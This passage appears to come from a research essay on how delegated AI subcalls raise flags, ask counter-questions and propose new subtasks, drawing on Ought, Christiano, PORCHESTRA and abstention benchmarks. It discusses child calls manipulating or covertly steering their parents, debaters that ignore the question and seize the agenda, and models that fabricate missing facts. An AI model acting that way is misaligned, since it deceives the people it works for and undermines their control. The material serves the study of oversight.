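Christiano has proposed making such attacks harder by requiring every question and returned result that a worker reads to come from a fixed, finite set. Without this restriction, a worker can read any text that fits into the time available, including whatever subcalls return. With it, designers could try to verify that nothing in the set would corrupt the worker. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, those sizes correspond to phrases of about two words and seven words.

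Limiting each worker to a small input sacrifices much of what the worker knows. A translator who sees a whole sentence uses knowledge of both languages that they could not fully explain, and they can't use much of it if they see only two words at a time. Because the set of inputs is finite, designers could in principle replace the worker with a lookup table of its responses. Any skill the system has beyond the table must come from how it divides up the work, so people would need to know how to break down difficult tasks explicitly before they could use it. The tree also needs many more calls, since each handles so little.

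Christiano thinks narrow calls could still handle large inputs. He played three informal rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of a picture. One debater might claim the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support that with a simpler claim about the lines at the edge of an ear, and so on down to a single pixel, the only part of the picture the judge may see. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Three rounds are not much evidence, but the game shows how a worker might use information without reading all of it.

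Most kinds of flag fit easily within the restriction. A bare flag adds one possible input to a set of perhaps 100 million, and one that gives a reason and a word number adds at most 100. Twenty words of free text would add 10⁸⁰ possible inputs, far more than the number Christiano considered probably unsafe. The child could instead store its explanation and return a pointer, Ought's term for a reference that a call can pass on without opening. The parent would see only "ambiguous, explanation #1". It could then ask another call whether #1 mentions a unit of measurement, and that call could examine the explanation in small pieces. This gives the parent some of the benefit of free text but requires more calls.

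Restricting flags achieves little if answers remain unrestricted, because a manipulative child can put its message in the answer instead. The restriction matters most when answers are already narrow. For example, if the parent expects a number of kilowatts, the reason for a flag is the only place the child can write prose.

Even if each flag can only give one of five reasons, twelve flags in a row can form 5¹² different sequences, or about 244 million, which is more than 10⁸. The limit therefore has to cover everything in the workspace that a worker can read, including the flags from earlier attempts. A child can also steer its parent without sending any text. For example, it could flag every question about the depot's electrical supply as ambiguous until the parent settled for asking about the number of parking spaces. A parent that suspected this could give the same wording to a second,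 independent child and see whether it objected too.

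## Asking the parent a question

Asking the parent a question requires more machinery than raising a flag, because the child has to continue after the parent replies. A child given "What is the depot's capacity?" can flag it as ambiguous and stop. But if it asks "Do you mean parking spaces or electrical supply?", it may already have opened the site file and found both figures, so someone has to record its progress and combine that record with the reply.

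The parent also has to be free to reply. It is normally waiting for the child's result, and if the child waits for the parent too, neither can continue. The child must therefore return control to the parent when it asks a question. This is impossible in one arrangement that Ought considered for human workers, where the parent writes a simple program to combine the results of its subcalls, such as one that adds two numbers, and then leaves. The parent is then no longer there to explain what it meant by a word like "capacity".

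### Return and call again

The simplest implementation stores only the parent's workspace. The child finds both figures in the site file, returns its question labelled "counter-question" and ends. The parent then makes a new call with the reply written into the subtask: "What is the depot's capacity? This means its electrical supply." A second child, which has no record of the first, opens the file again and returns 1,200 kW.

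If q is the original subtask, c the counter-question and r the parent's reply, the two calls are

f(q) = c

f(q, c, r) = 1,200 kW

The parent can leave out c if r makes sense without it. If the second child has a question of its own, the third call includes two questions and two replies, and so on.

Ending the call with a question is close to raising a flag with a question as its reason, so a harness that already handles flags needs only one more label. But the first child's work is lost. That matters little if the child has only read two figures in a file, which takes a minute, but if it has made 50 subcalls before asking, its successor may have to repeat them all. The child can reduce the loss by attaching notes, and if those include both figures, the parent may not need a second call.

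The system can also save each worker's response and reuse it whenever the same input recurs, which Ought calls caching. The second child's subtask has new wording, so its first step needs a worker. If the second child then asks a subcall for the rating of the depot's connection in the same words the first child used, the system can supply the saved answer.

When a child returns a question and the parent calls again with the answer, context stays limited, because the second child sees only what the parent wrote into its subtask. The difficulty is in answering the question, because a different worker may have taken over the parent's workspace and can reply "electrical supply" only if the notes there show what the figure is for.

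### Suspend and resume

The second implementation keeps the child available after it has replied. Ought calls this "internal dialog" and took it from Strong HCH, Christiano's extension of HCH. In HCH, a copy of Hugh gives one answer and disappears, whereas Strong HCH lets Hugh go back to the same copy and include pointers to other copies in his messages.

Ought separates creating an agent from sending it a message. The root worker first gets a pointer, @1, to an agent that has not yet seen anything. She sends "What is the depot's capacity?" to @1 and receives the counter-question together with a new pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after reading the file and asking. She sends "Electrical supply" to @2, and receives "1,200 kW" and a pointer @3. If s is the agent's state and m a message, each step has the form

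g(s, m) = (reply, s′)

where s′ is the new state. The old state does not change. The root worker can therefore return to @2, send "Parking" this time, and get "60 buses" from a version of the agent that never received her first reply. A parent that isn't sure which reading it needs can try both without either affecting the other.

Ought's example shows that a resumable child may not have to ask the parent a question. A worker asks an agent for the size of a football field and learns that an American football field covers 4,351 square metres. She then asks the same agent "What about a soccer field?" and gets 7,140. The agent picked one sport and named it, so she could follow up. The child at the depot could likewise reply "60 parking spaces" and wait to see if the parent wanted something else. This saves an exchange if the guess is right, but the parent has to notice if it is wrong.

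Nobody can store a person's state of mind and resume from it later, let alone several times. Ought works around this by extending its practice of handing a waiting workspace to another worker. It treats the written workspace as the agent's state, and whoever is available picks up the follow-up message. The usual layout, with a question at the top and a reply that ends the work, no longer fits, so Ought replaces it with a running list of messages received and actions taken. At the depot, the new worker would see the subtask, the search of the site file, the counter-question and the parent's reply, but not anything the first worker noticed and didn't write down. If the first worker saw that the file was ten years old and made no note of it, the new worker may return 1,200 kW without a warning.

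With human workers, asking the parent a question is similar to returning and being called again, since in both cases a new person reads a written record. The advantage of asking is that the record includes the child's own notes as well as what the parent chose to put in a new subtask. Asking is easier with language models, because a harness can save the full text of a model's conversation and reload it.

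This design gradually weakens the limit on a child's context. A child still sees only its own work and what its parent sends, but both accumulate, and after ten follow-ups it may know most of the parent's plan. That could help it notice when a later subtask doesn't serve that plan, but it could also tempt the parent to stop dividing the problem. A parent who can consult a model more capable than themselves might keep going back to the same child until the entire problem was in one workspace. The system might still give good answers, but it would no longer be doing factored cognition at that level. Limiting the number of follow-ups, or how much of a workspace a worker can see at once, would discourage this, but workers would lose some useful memory.

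### Look instead of asking

A child may be able to find out what its parent meant without sending it a message. Ought's "reflection" command turns the whole tree of workspaces into data and gives the worker a pointer to it. In Ought's example, a worker does not know which unit to use in her reply. She could ask her parent, but instead she asks a subcall which unit would be most useful and passes it the pointer. The subcall can examine the workspaces above hers and replies "m²".

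The child call working on the depot could ask a subcall which meaning of "capacity" its parent needs. The subcall follows the pointer to the root call's workspace and reads the council's question about 40 electric buses and the 2,000 kW figure. It replies "electrical supply, in kW", and the child returns 1,200 kW. The root call isn't told that the child was unsure. No call has to stop and restart, and the method works even if the parent has left a program in its place.

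Ought expects reflection to replace communication only where the workers' unwritten knowledge matters little compared with what is in the workspaces. Reflection can also spread a parent's mistakes. The child that received the question about the 2019 charger upgrade would see that its parent believed there had been an upgrade, perhaps with no sign of how vague that belief was, and might treat it as confirmation. Asking the parent "How do you know there was an upgrade?" would give it a reason to reconsider.

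A child asks a question only when it suspects a problem, and "How many buses can park at the depot?" gives it no reason to suspect one. If every child routinely checked the workspaces above it before replying, this one would discover that the council wanted to charge the buses and could warn its parent. Such checks would take a lot of work in a large tree, and they may not work well. Each call can read only a small part of the tree, so understanding the whole may be as hard as any other problem that people try to solve in small pieces. Ought worries that a system might need to reflect well before it can fix the faults that keep it from doing so.

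Reflection has a mixed effect on limited context. The child reads very little, because its subcalls examine the other workspaces piece by piece and send back a few words, whereas Vaniver's "stack trace" would have made every call read the questions above it. But the parent no longer controls what its child can find out, which matters when the parent has withheld something on purpose. For example, if the root call already has a figure of 2,000 kW for the supply and needs an independent check, a child that inspects the workspaces above it will see the number it is supposed to be testing.

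### Questions in reply to questions

People often reply to a question with another question. In *Query responses*, Łupkowski and Ginzburg (2016) sorted 1,051 examples from recorded speech in the British National Corpus into seven types. The largest type, with 832 examples, was the clarification request, in which the listener asks about something in the first question that they did not fully understand. For example, when one speaker asked "What's Hamlet about?", the other replied "Hamlet?"

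They also counted how often the first speaker's question eventually got an answer, except after clarification requests. The table gives their figures. The examples are possible replies to the question "How many buses can the depot charge?"

| Type of reply | Example at the depot | Number in the corpus | First question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | "Do you mean all at once?" | 832 | not reported |
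| Dependent question | "How much power does each bus draw?" | 108 | 63% |
| Question about motive | "Why do you want to know?" | 41 | 51% |
| Evasion | "How many do you think?" | 26 | 12% |
| Indirect answer | "Didn't I just tell you it was 24?" | 22 | 100% |
| Question about the form of the answer | "Do you need an exact number?" | 16 | 81% |
| Question that ignores the first | "Who left the gate open?" | 6 | 17% |

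Only the parent, or something it wrote, can settle a clarification request. Any call that can find the missing fact can answer a dependent question, so a child should normally try a subcall of its own before it interrupts its parent with one. A question about the form of the answer may not need a reply, since the child can often give both forms.

Questions about motive should be more acceptable between calls than they are between people. Łupkowski and Ginzburg group them with adversarial replies, and their examples include "What's it got to do with you?" But a child with limited context has a good reason to ask what its answer is for, because the purpose would settle the meaning of "capacity". It should ask in order to choose between answers, without making the parent justify the request.

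In 21 of the 26 examples of evasion, the first speaker answered the question that came back, but they got an answer to their own question in only 3. A parent would likewise waste its budget answering an evasive child's questions. It would also have trouble recognising an evasion from a single exchange. Five annotators who sorted the same 100 examples agreed unanimously on only about half. In one example, a couple was choosing food, and one asked what the other would like to start with. The other replied "What do you want?" Three annotators called this a dependent question and two called it an evasion. A harness could get better evidence by recording, over many subtasks, how often a child gives an answer after receiving a reply to its question.

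Most of the corpus examples come from free conversation, which is unlike delegated work. Łupkowski and Ginzburg also looked at electronics tutorials and calls to travel agents. In the tutorials, 28 of 45 examples were dependent questions and 10 were clarification requests. Dependent questions made up 7 of the 8 examples from the travel agent calls. All but one of these dependent questions led to an answer. The samples are small, but they suggest that people working on a shared task ask mostly about missing facts. Child calls might need more clarification than these speakers did, because a customer and a travel agent each know roughly what the other is trying to do.

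### When the parent does not know either

Suppose a child has to work out how many buses the depot can charge, and it asks its parent how much power each bus draws. If the parent doesn't know and no other child can find out, the parent has to ask its own parent.

The parent should rewrite the question before passing it on. The call above may have asked only whether the depot was ready for electric buses, and it may lack the context to tell why the average power of a bus matters. The reply also needs rewriting as it is passed back down. Every call along the route has to be suspended or called again, so the number of messages grows with each level the question goes up.

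If no call has the figure, the question must go to the user, here the council. Ought treats the user differently from an agent inside the system. A parent can send a message to @2 and then return to @2 as it was before the message, but the council can't forget a question it has read. If many workers could write to the council directly, their messages would interfere with each other.

Ought's first solution is a pointer, &1, that nobody can copy. A worker who passes it to a subcall loses it. Sending the user a message uses up the pointer, and the user's reply comes with a new one, &2. The child that needs the power figure could therefore question the council directly if each call above it passed the pointer down. No other branch could contact the council in the meantime, and the child would have to return &2 with its answer for other calls to use the pointer.

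In the second solution, only the top of the tree communicates with the user. The root question becomes "Given the conversation so far, what message should we send next?" On the first run, subcalls pass the request for the power figure up the tree, and the system outputs it. The council replies "50 kW", and the system runs again with that exchange added to the conversation. This is return and call again, applied to the root question. A complete rerun would repeat the search for the depot's supply, so Ought suggests making workspaces persistent and marking as stale only those that depend on the new message. The system can also pass a written record of its state from one run to the next.

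The council may not know the figure either, perhaps because it has not chosen a bus. The child could then return a conditional answer that gives the number of buses the depot can charge at each likely power. The council can then see which figure its decision depends on, and no call has to stay suspended while somebody chooses a bus.

### Resumable subagents in current tools

Some recent agent systems let a parent choose between starting a new child and continuing an existing one. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a lead agent delegates programming subtasks to workers. The lead's delegation tool takes a task and, optionally, the identifier of an existing worker. If the lead gives an identifier, that worker continues from its earlier conversation; otherwise, the harness starts a new worker with no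 history.

Each worker sees only its own subtask and, in the standard set-up, cannot exchange messages while it runs. It can still ask a question by ending its run with one. The lead can then resume that worker with a reply, or include the reply in a new worker's task. One optional argument therefore provides the first two designs.

Samway and colleagues tested the harness on ProgramBench, 200 tasks in which agents receive a working program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The strongest of their three main models was GPT-5.6 Sol. When they told a Sol lead to use Sol workers for planning, writing and checking the code, between 38% and 48% of its delegations went to a worker it had used before. When they told it to use workers only for planning, it never reused one. These figures include workers resumed for any reason, such as to revise a test, so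 they do not measure how often workers asked questions.

A further test gives a rough idea of how useful it is to resume old workers. The harness normally allowed five different workers per task, and Samway and colleagues raised the limit to twenty. Leads that used workers at every stage then started two or three more per task, mostly instead of resuming old ones. Across the ten configurations tested, average scores changed by at most 1.6 points in either direction, while cost rose by between 5% and 17% in seven of them. New workers therefore seem to have been adequate substitutes for resumed ones, but that may not hold when a question interrupts the work. Workers on ProgramBench shared a set of files, so a new worker could read its predecessor's code, whereas a child that has only been reading and thinking may leave nothing for its replacement to use.

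*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji et al., 2026) tests how well a model manages subagents, and each of its 41 scenarios includes tasks where the managing model has to choose between starting a new session and continuing an existing one. The overall score combines task completion with how well the manager assigned models, tools and files, and does not grade the choice of session separately. The results on files are relevant to limited context, because under all twelve managing models, subagents on average opened fewer than half the files the manager had made available. Sharing more would not always prevent questions, since the child at the depot could not have learned from extra files which capacity its parent meant.

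Samway and colleagues also tried letting agents send messages while they worked, in teams where the lead kept working after delegating and so was free to reply. When instructed to use workers at every stage, a Sol lead replied to 74% of questions from Sol workers, usually within seconds, but to only 16% of those from workers running on Luna, a much cheaper model. Part of this gap may come from the way they counted replies, which included a reply only if it arrived before the worker sent anything else. The harness also rejected about half of the Luna workers' messages, often because they were addressed to an agent that did not exist.

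Adding messages did not improve the results. The all-Sol team's score changed by 0.4 points, within the margin of error, and the all-Luna team's fell by 7.1 points. This is weak evidence about counter-questions, since most messages were progress reports to a lead that would receive the workers' results anyway.

Sol's workers most often asked where to find the original program after one of them had overwritten the copy they were using. The lead knew of another copy and gave its location. The exchange worked, but the lead could have avoided it by putting the location in every subtask. When several children ask the same question, the parent should add the reply to the subtasks it has not yet handed out.

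## Proposing a different subtask

A counter-question leaves the parent to repair the subtask, but sometimes the child is better placed to do it. For example, the child that was asked for the cable ratings was the only one that had seen that the site file gives a limit for the whole connection instead of individual ratings, so it could reformulate the subtask as a question about that limit.

Let q be the subtask the child received, q′ the one it would prefer, and a′ the correct answer to q′. The child can answer q′ silently, answer it and say so, or propose it and wait for approval:

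silent: f(q) = a′

declared: f(q) = (q′, a′)

proposed: f(q) = q′

### Three replies about the charger upgrade

Suppose one child has already reported to the root call that the depot's connection supplies 1,200 kW. The root call then asks a second child how much power the 2019 charger upgrade added. The second child finds no record of an upgrade. It correctly guesses that the root call needs to find out how much power the depot has today, so it looks that up instead and finds 1,200 kW.

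If the child returns "1,200 kW" without comment, the parent adds it to the 1,200 kW it already has. The total of 2,400 kW would charge 48 buses, so the root call tells the council to go ahead with 40, although the depot can charge only 24. The child correctly answered a better question, but "0 kW", a poor answer to the original question, would have led to the right advice.

The parent can't detect this error because its workspace pairs the old question with the answer to the new one. The figure looks plausible for an upgrade, so it seems to confirm that one took place. The mistake can also persist after the task ends. If the system caches answers, it will return 1,200 kW to any later call that asks about the upgrade in the same words. If developers use the tree's questions and answers as training data, as Christiano and colleagues did, the model learns the false pair.

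A declared reformulation would read: "I found no record of a 2019 upgrade. I answered 'How much power can the connection supply today?' instead, and the answer is 1,200 kW." The parent recognises the figure as one it already had and doesn't add it twice, but the child's work is wasted. Like a flag, the return still needs its own label.

A proposal avoids that waste. The child sends only the new question, the parent replies that it already has that figure, and the child stops. If the parent had wanted to know whether the chargers were new, it could also say that the proposed question wouldn't help. But every proposal costs an extra exchange. Suppose the exchange costs m calls, answering q′ costs c, and the parent accepts with probability p. Proposing costs m + pc calls on average, and answering straight away costs c, so proposing is cheaper when

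m < (1 − p)c

With m = 1 and p = 0.9, a 50-call answer takes 46 calls on average if the child proposes the new subtask first. A two-call answer takes 2.8 calls on average that way, so the child should answer the new subtask without proposing it first, and declare the change.

Instructing children to declare reformulations doesn't help when a child changes the question without identifying the change. The child that took "capacity" to mean parking treated its reading as the question asked. A harness could catch some of these cases by requiring every answer to restate its question, though this would give the parent one more line to read per answer.

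### Better questions than the one asked

A child that changes a subtask to serve its parent's purpose might eventually replace it with something the parent never had in mind. The essay *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* argues that very capable systems would usually do this. It discusses training by debate, in which two AI systems offer competing answers and a human judge picks a winner. The winning system is rewarded, which affects how both behave later.

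In the essay's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues that choosing his answer would be best for the world. The judge's instructions are to choose the best answer to the question. The argument that she will choose Bob has five premises:

1. A judge who cares about consequences is always really deciding which choice would do the most good.
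2. If enough is at stake, she will act on that judgement even when it conflicts with her instructions.
3. With ideal debaters a great deal is always at stake, because they can always offer some extremely valuable information.
4. The most valuable information will rarely have anything to do with the question.
5. The judge has a reason to reward this information even though she has already read it, because her choice trains the debaters to provide more.

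Bob could write "4" and then add his plan. But if answers have a maximum length, every character he uses for arithmetic leaves less room for the plan, which the judge values more. The author gives a more everyday example in the comments, where somebody asks what time to have lunch and one debater replies that the building is on fire. Few people would want the judge to prefer "One o'clock would be best" to that warning.

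The essay predicts that systems will move towards this behaviour gradually, from clarifying a question to adjusting it, generalising it, extending it, adding to it and finally ignoring it. The child makes a small, useful adjustment when it replaces the cable ratings with the limit of the whole connection, but no obvious boundary separates such adjustments from later ones that the asker would not want. Once the system ignores questions, people can't steer it by asking different ones, or protect themselves by asking only questions to which a dishonest answer would do little harm.

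HCH has the same problem even without a judge, because it returns whatever Hugh would return if he had enormous help. Suppose that answering the best question HCH can think of would improve the world 1,000 times as much as answering the question asked. If HCH shares Hugh's values, it will answer the better question. It may never return to the original, which could rank behind 100,000 more important ones. The asker could ask HCH what to ask next, but that would give HCH control of the agenda.

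One commenter on the essay doubted that rewarding answers that ignore the question could be both rational and harmful. The commenter argued that a sensible judge would know if this was a bad idea and refuse, so any harm must come from judges who have been misled. The author replied that judges would sometimes be right to reward such answers, and that this makes manipulation harder to recognise. If a trustworthy system sometimes ignores the question for good reasons, people can't conclude much from seeing a system ignore one.

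Restricting debaters to yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers would largely solve the problem in practice, but it would prevent them from pointing out a misunderstanding in the question, which is sometimes the only safe reply. The essay presents having people judge small parts of a debate separately as more promising, since a judge who sees only one part is less likely to read the full case for breaking the rules. Limited context should similarly help child calls. A child that sees only a question about cables has little reason to bring up human extinction, so the argument applies more strongly to the root call than to calls far below it.

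The essay presents no experiments. Its author is over 99% confident that the problem exists for ideal debaters and human judges who care about consequences, but is less sure how much it matters in practice. The author also notes that the argument may not apply to a system built by amplifying an obedient assistant instead of a person.

### An assistant that keeps to the question

The suggestion of leaving politics to a safer successor could also apply to badly chosen questions. Researchers could first build a modest assistant that works on whatever they ask, even when they ask the wrong thing, and have it help them design a system that deals with such questions. They would waste some of the assistant's work, but they would keep control of the agenda.

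Such an assistant would be welcome, but nobody has shown that HCH would be one. The main reason to trust HCH is that it does what Hugh would do, and Hugh would sometimes abandon the question. If HCH kept to the question even then, it would no longer be imitating him, and we would need a different reason to trust it in those cases.

As an extreme example, suppose someone asks "What is the capital of France?" and Hugh knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. If HCH imitates him faithfully, it replies "42". A filter could block replies that don't name a city, but Hugh would still want to communicate the number and would look for an allowed reply that conveyed it. The filter would be less reliable the more capable the system was.

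Keeping to the question is also hard to define. Under a very strict definition, the child at the depot would have to give a figure for an upgrade that never happened. A looser rule could let a child propose any subtask but work on a new one only after its parent agreed. The parent would still decide what the child works on, though a sufficiently persuasive child might get approval for almost anything.

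### Revision requests in PORCHESTRA

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, describe a system called PORCHESTRA that works roughly this way. A parent call, the orchestrator, sets up each subagent with four things:

Φ = (g, C, Ω, B)

Here g is the subgoal, C the background information, Ω the set of tools and B the budget, measured in steps. At each step, the subagent either uses a tool or sends a message to the orchestrator. It sends "submit" to return a result, "stop" to abandon the current approach, and "revise" to ask the orchestrator to change any of g, C, Ω and B.

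Each message has three parts: a status, which covers the subagent's progress and what is blocking it; a request for a change; and evidence, which consists of the tool outputs that support the request. In the version for web research, the subagent must quote those outputs word for word. The orchestrator then decides whether to revise the subagent's set-up, end its work or start another subagent. If it revises the set-up, the same subagent resumes with its history intact and a note of the changes. In HTN-Orchestrate, built by Deng and colleagues, the orchestrator instead reads the workers' reports and can respond to gaps by sending out more workers with more focused instructions.

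Feng and colleagues describe a test case in which a subtask was missing an input. The user wanted to save every loft apartment in the postal code with the lowest property crime rate. The orchestrator already had the rates for 18 postal codes, so it asked a subagent to look up the other 12 and compare all 30, but it didn't include the 18 rates. The subagent found that the lowest of its 12 rates was 12.17, then asked for the missing rates and warned that it might otherwise save lofts in the wrong place. The orchestrator sent the rates, and one was 3.44. If the subagent had compared only its 12 postal codes without saying so, it would have saved the wrong apartments.

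In another case, the subagent had to find Greenland's 2020 population estimate as Wikipedia gave it on 1 January 2021, but it could only search the web and read current pages. After 26 tool calls, it asked for access to older versions of the page. The orchestrator left the goal unchanged, gave the subagent a tool for running code and explained how to query Wikipedia's page history. The next call found the figure, 56,081, though the subagent could have asked much sooner.

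In all these tests, Feng and colleagues also showed subagents the user's original task, which relaxes the rule of limited context. The subagents could check a subtask against its purpose without anything like Ought's reflection command. The tests therefore don't measure how well revision requests work when subagents see only their own subtasks.

### Success rates and costs

Feng and colleagues compared PORCHESTRA with seven other systems. Two used a single agent, and two fixed their team and plan before starting. MAS² could revise its plan after certain events, such as errors. Orchestra-o1 and AOrchestra could change their instructions only between subagent runs.

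The researchers used three sets of tasks. The first was GAIA's 165 research questions, which require tools and web pages. The second was 128 scenarios from GAIA2, in which an agent manages simulated email, calendars and other applications while new messages arrive. The third was 100 software faults from SWE-Bench Verified. The table shows the percentage of tasks that PORCHESTRA completed, with the best result from the other seven systems in brackets.

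| Model running the subagents | GAIA | GAIA2 | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5 (63.6) | 47.7 (39.8) | 71 (70) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.2 (76.4) | 53.9 (46.9) | 77 (76) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.6 (75.2) | 55.5 (44.5) | 79 (78) |

PORCHESTRA had the highest score in all nine comparisons. Feng and colleagues report an average improvement of 9.1% over the best alternative, a relative figure equal to about 4.6 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, the lead was one task in a hundred with each model. Most of the advantage came from GAIA2, where circumstances change while the subagent is working. There PORCHESTRA scored 8 to 14 points higher than AOrchestra, which can't revise a subagent's instructions during a run.

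However, subagents on GAIA2 could send a request without noticing a problem, because their instructions told them to send a "revise" message whenever a new notification arrived. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a cab only if a guest confirmed a reservation within three minutes. The subagent sent the orchestrator three requests, each prompted by a new email, and the third led to the booking. AOrchestra failed the same scenario because its subagents concluded that the guest had not confirmed. This shows the value of reporting news promptly, but the original subtask was not necessarily ill-posed.

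The researchers also blocked one kind of revision at a time. Success on GAIA2 fell by 10.2 points when the orchestrator couldn't change the subgoal, 7.8 when it couldn't change the background information, 7.1 for the tools and 6.3 for the budget. The large effect of changing subgoals may partly reflect the notifications, and Feng and colleagues don't report how often subagents requested each kind of change. In a separate test, they removed one part of the messages at a time. Success fell in every case, and fell most when they removed the evidence, which left the orchestrator to decide whether to trust a request without seeing the tool outputs behind it.

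PORCHESTRA was also cheaper than the two systems that revised their plans between runs. With DeepSeek-V3.2 running the subagents, PORCHESTRA cost about 10 US cents per GAIA2 task, compared with 17 for AOrchestra and 16 for Orchestra-o1. Messages between the subagents and the orchestrator made up 9% of PORCHESTRA's cost on GAIA2 and an estimated 35% on GAIA, where its total was about 8 cents per task, only a cent less than AOrchestra's. On both sets of tasks, the messages saved more than they cost by reducing what the subagents and the orchestrator spent on everything else.

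### Taking tools away

To see how quickly subagents reacted to a problem, Feng and colleagues withdrew access to tools at random points during a run. Subagents that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. The researchers compared this with calling in the orchestrator only when a subagent finished or hit an error, and with calling it in every 5, 10 or 20 steps.

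More frequent checks made recovery faster and more reliable but used more resources. In full GAIA2 tasks, they helped when requirements changed but could interrupt useful work and lower overall success. Checking only after an error missed problems that didn't produce one. Letting subagents decide when to ask gave the best overall results.

A simple calculation shows why waiting until the end of a run is slow. If a run lasts H steps and a problem is equally likely to appear at any point, the average wait is H/2. The chance that the orchestrator can respond within δ steps of the problem appearing is

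P(delay ≤ δ) = δ/H

for δ no greater than H. Subagents on GAIA2 had 30 steps by default. In a run of that length, the average wait would be 15 steps, and the chance of a response within 5 steps would be one in six.

An ill-posed subtask is faulty from the first step, so the orchestrator would have to wait all 30 steps instead of an average of 15. A subagent that can interrupt its run could therefore save even more time, but only if it recognises the fault, and an ill-posed subtask can be much harder to detect than a missing tool. A subagent finds out that a tool is missing when it tries to use it, whereas the question about the 2019 upgrade looks normal and the site file contains a plausible answer. Feng and colleagues didn't plant ill-posed subtasks in this test, so the 92% recovery rate doesn't measure how often subagents would object to them.

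### Training the parent on its children's requests

A request for revision helps with the current task, and the parent can also learn from it how to write better subtasks in future. Feng and colleagues developed a training method for this, On-Policy Orchestration Distillation (OPOD), and used it to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, as an orchestrator. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's decisions, then recorded it managing subagents on a large set of practice tasks.

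Another copy of Qwen3.5-9B reviews each of the orchestrator's decisions. It receives the information the orchestrator had at the time, the subagent's next actions and any request the subagent sent. If this shows that the orchestrator could have made a better decision, the reviewer writes a short hint. In the postal code case, the hint was to include the 18 known crime rates when delegating the task. The task eventually succeeded, so a reward based only on success would not have revealed this mistake.

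The method then compares the orchestrator's choices with and without the hint. Let s be the situation in which it made the decision and h the hint. A fixed copy of the orchestrator sees both and acts as the teacher, π⁺, while the model in training, π, sees only s. Training reduces the difference between their probabilities for each possible next word, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

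L_OPD = D_KL(π(· | s) ‖ π⁺(· | s, h))

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. The student therefore learns to act as if it had received the hint. A second term, L_RWR, trains it to repeat decisions from successful runs, and the total is

L = L_RWR + λL_OPD

where λ sets the weight given to the hints.

A subagent may ask for a change even when the orchestrator did nothing wrong. For example, the user might change their mind halfway through a task, making the original subgoal wrong in a way the orchestrator could not have known. The reviewer's instructions therefore say that a request does not prove the earlier decision was bad, and that the reviewer should give no hint if it is unsure. The reviewer can also criticise the orchestrator's response to a request. In one case, a subagent asked for help finding a website, and the orchestrator suggested an address it had not checked.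 The site turned out to sell essay-writing services, and the reviewer gave a hint telling the orchestrator not to offer unverified addresses.

The trained orchestrator scored 77.9% on GAIA and 49.2% on GAIA2, up from 72.4% and 43.8% after the initial imitation training. With the same subagents and the much stronger Gemini-3-Flash as orchestrator, PORCHESTRA scored slightly lower on GAIA, at 77.6%, but more than six points higher on GAIA2. Without the hints, the trained orchestrator scored 76.1% and 46.1%. With the hints but without the training on successful decisions, it scored 75.8% and 46.1%. Both parts of the method seem to help, though the hints added only about three points on GAIA2, or four scenarios out of 128.

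The benefit also depended on the details of the training. Feng and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the hints on GAIA2. A weight of 1 worked best, but the worst of the three scored 44.5%, which was lower than using no hints. Two other ways of measuring the difference between teacher and student also scored lower than using no hints, at 43.0% and 45.3%. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about noise, some positive weight will bring the training signal closer to the ideal one, but the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular weight will work.

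OPOD trains only the orchestrator. The subagents keep the same models and instructions, so they aren't rewarded for useful requests or penalised for unnecessary ones. Feng and colleagues observe that strong models can often recognise when they need to change their approach and say so. If a weaker subagent misses a fault in its subtask and never asks for a revision, the reviewer has to find the orchestrator's mistake from the record of the run alone.

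## Whether models object when they are able to

A child can let a faulty subtask pass for two reasons. It may not notice the fault, or it may notice and answer anyway. If it objects only to faults it has noticed, the chance that it objects to an ill-posed subtask is

P(objects) = P(notices) × P(objects | notices)

A subcall might object to 20% of ill-posed subtasks because it detects 80% of them but reports only a quarter of those, or because it detects only 20% and reports every one. A clearer way to send a flag could raise the rate a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Most experiments measure only the overall rate, and in most of them the model is answering a user, not a parent call.

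### Noticing a fault and answering anyway

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* is an attempt to separate the two abilities in five open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Their prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information, so they had a flag available. On spoiled competition problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used the flag 17% of the time, and Qwen3-14B, the best of the five, used it 54% of the time. On easier word problems, the range was 31% to 82%.

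In some of the failures, the model made up information. For example, one model added a $9.99 handling charge to a problem about buying an appliance in instalments. In other runs, the model kept trying new approaches until it reached a 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that information was missing.

The researchers then interrupted the models partway through their working and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had gone over the limit, the interrupted model correctly said that it didn't know. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and often got a correct explanation. This is weaker evidence of noticing, because the request reveals that something is wrong. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. By the end of the working, most of these could distinguish answerable from unanswerable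 problems with over 80% accuracy. Du and Hu's results on impossible problems support the same conclusion, though a classifier may detect information that the model never uses.

The best evidence that these models were failing to flag unanswerable problems comes from an intervention. When a classifier indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and encouraged it to abstain. Abstention on the competition problems rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

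The models in these tests were responding to a user, but the result should also apply to a child that receives a self-contained problem with a missing number, since the child sees the same text a user would have sent. It is weaker evidence about false assumptions such as the 2019 charger upgrade.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

*AbstentionBench* covers more kinds of question. It tests 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions and counts a response as abstention if it admits ignorance, adds a caveat or points out what is wrong with the question. Results ranged from almost zero on a medical set to nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer. Model size made little difference, even between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

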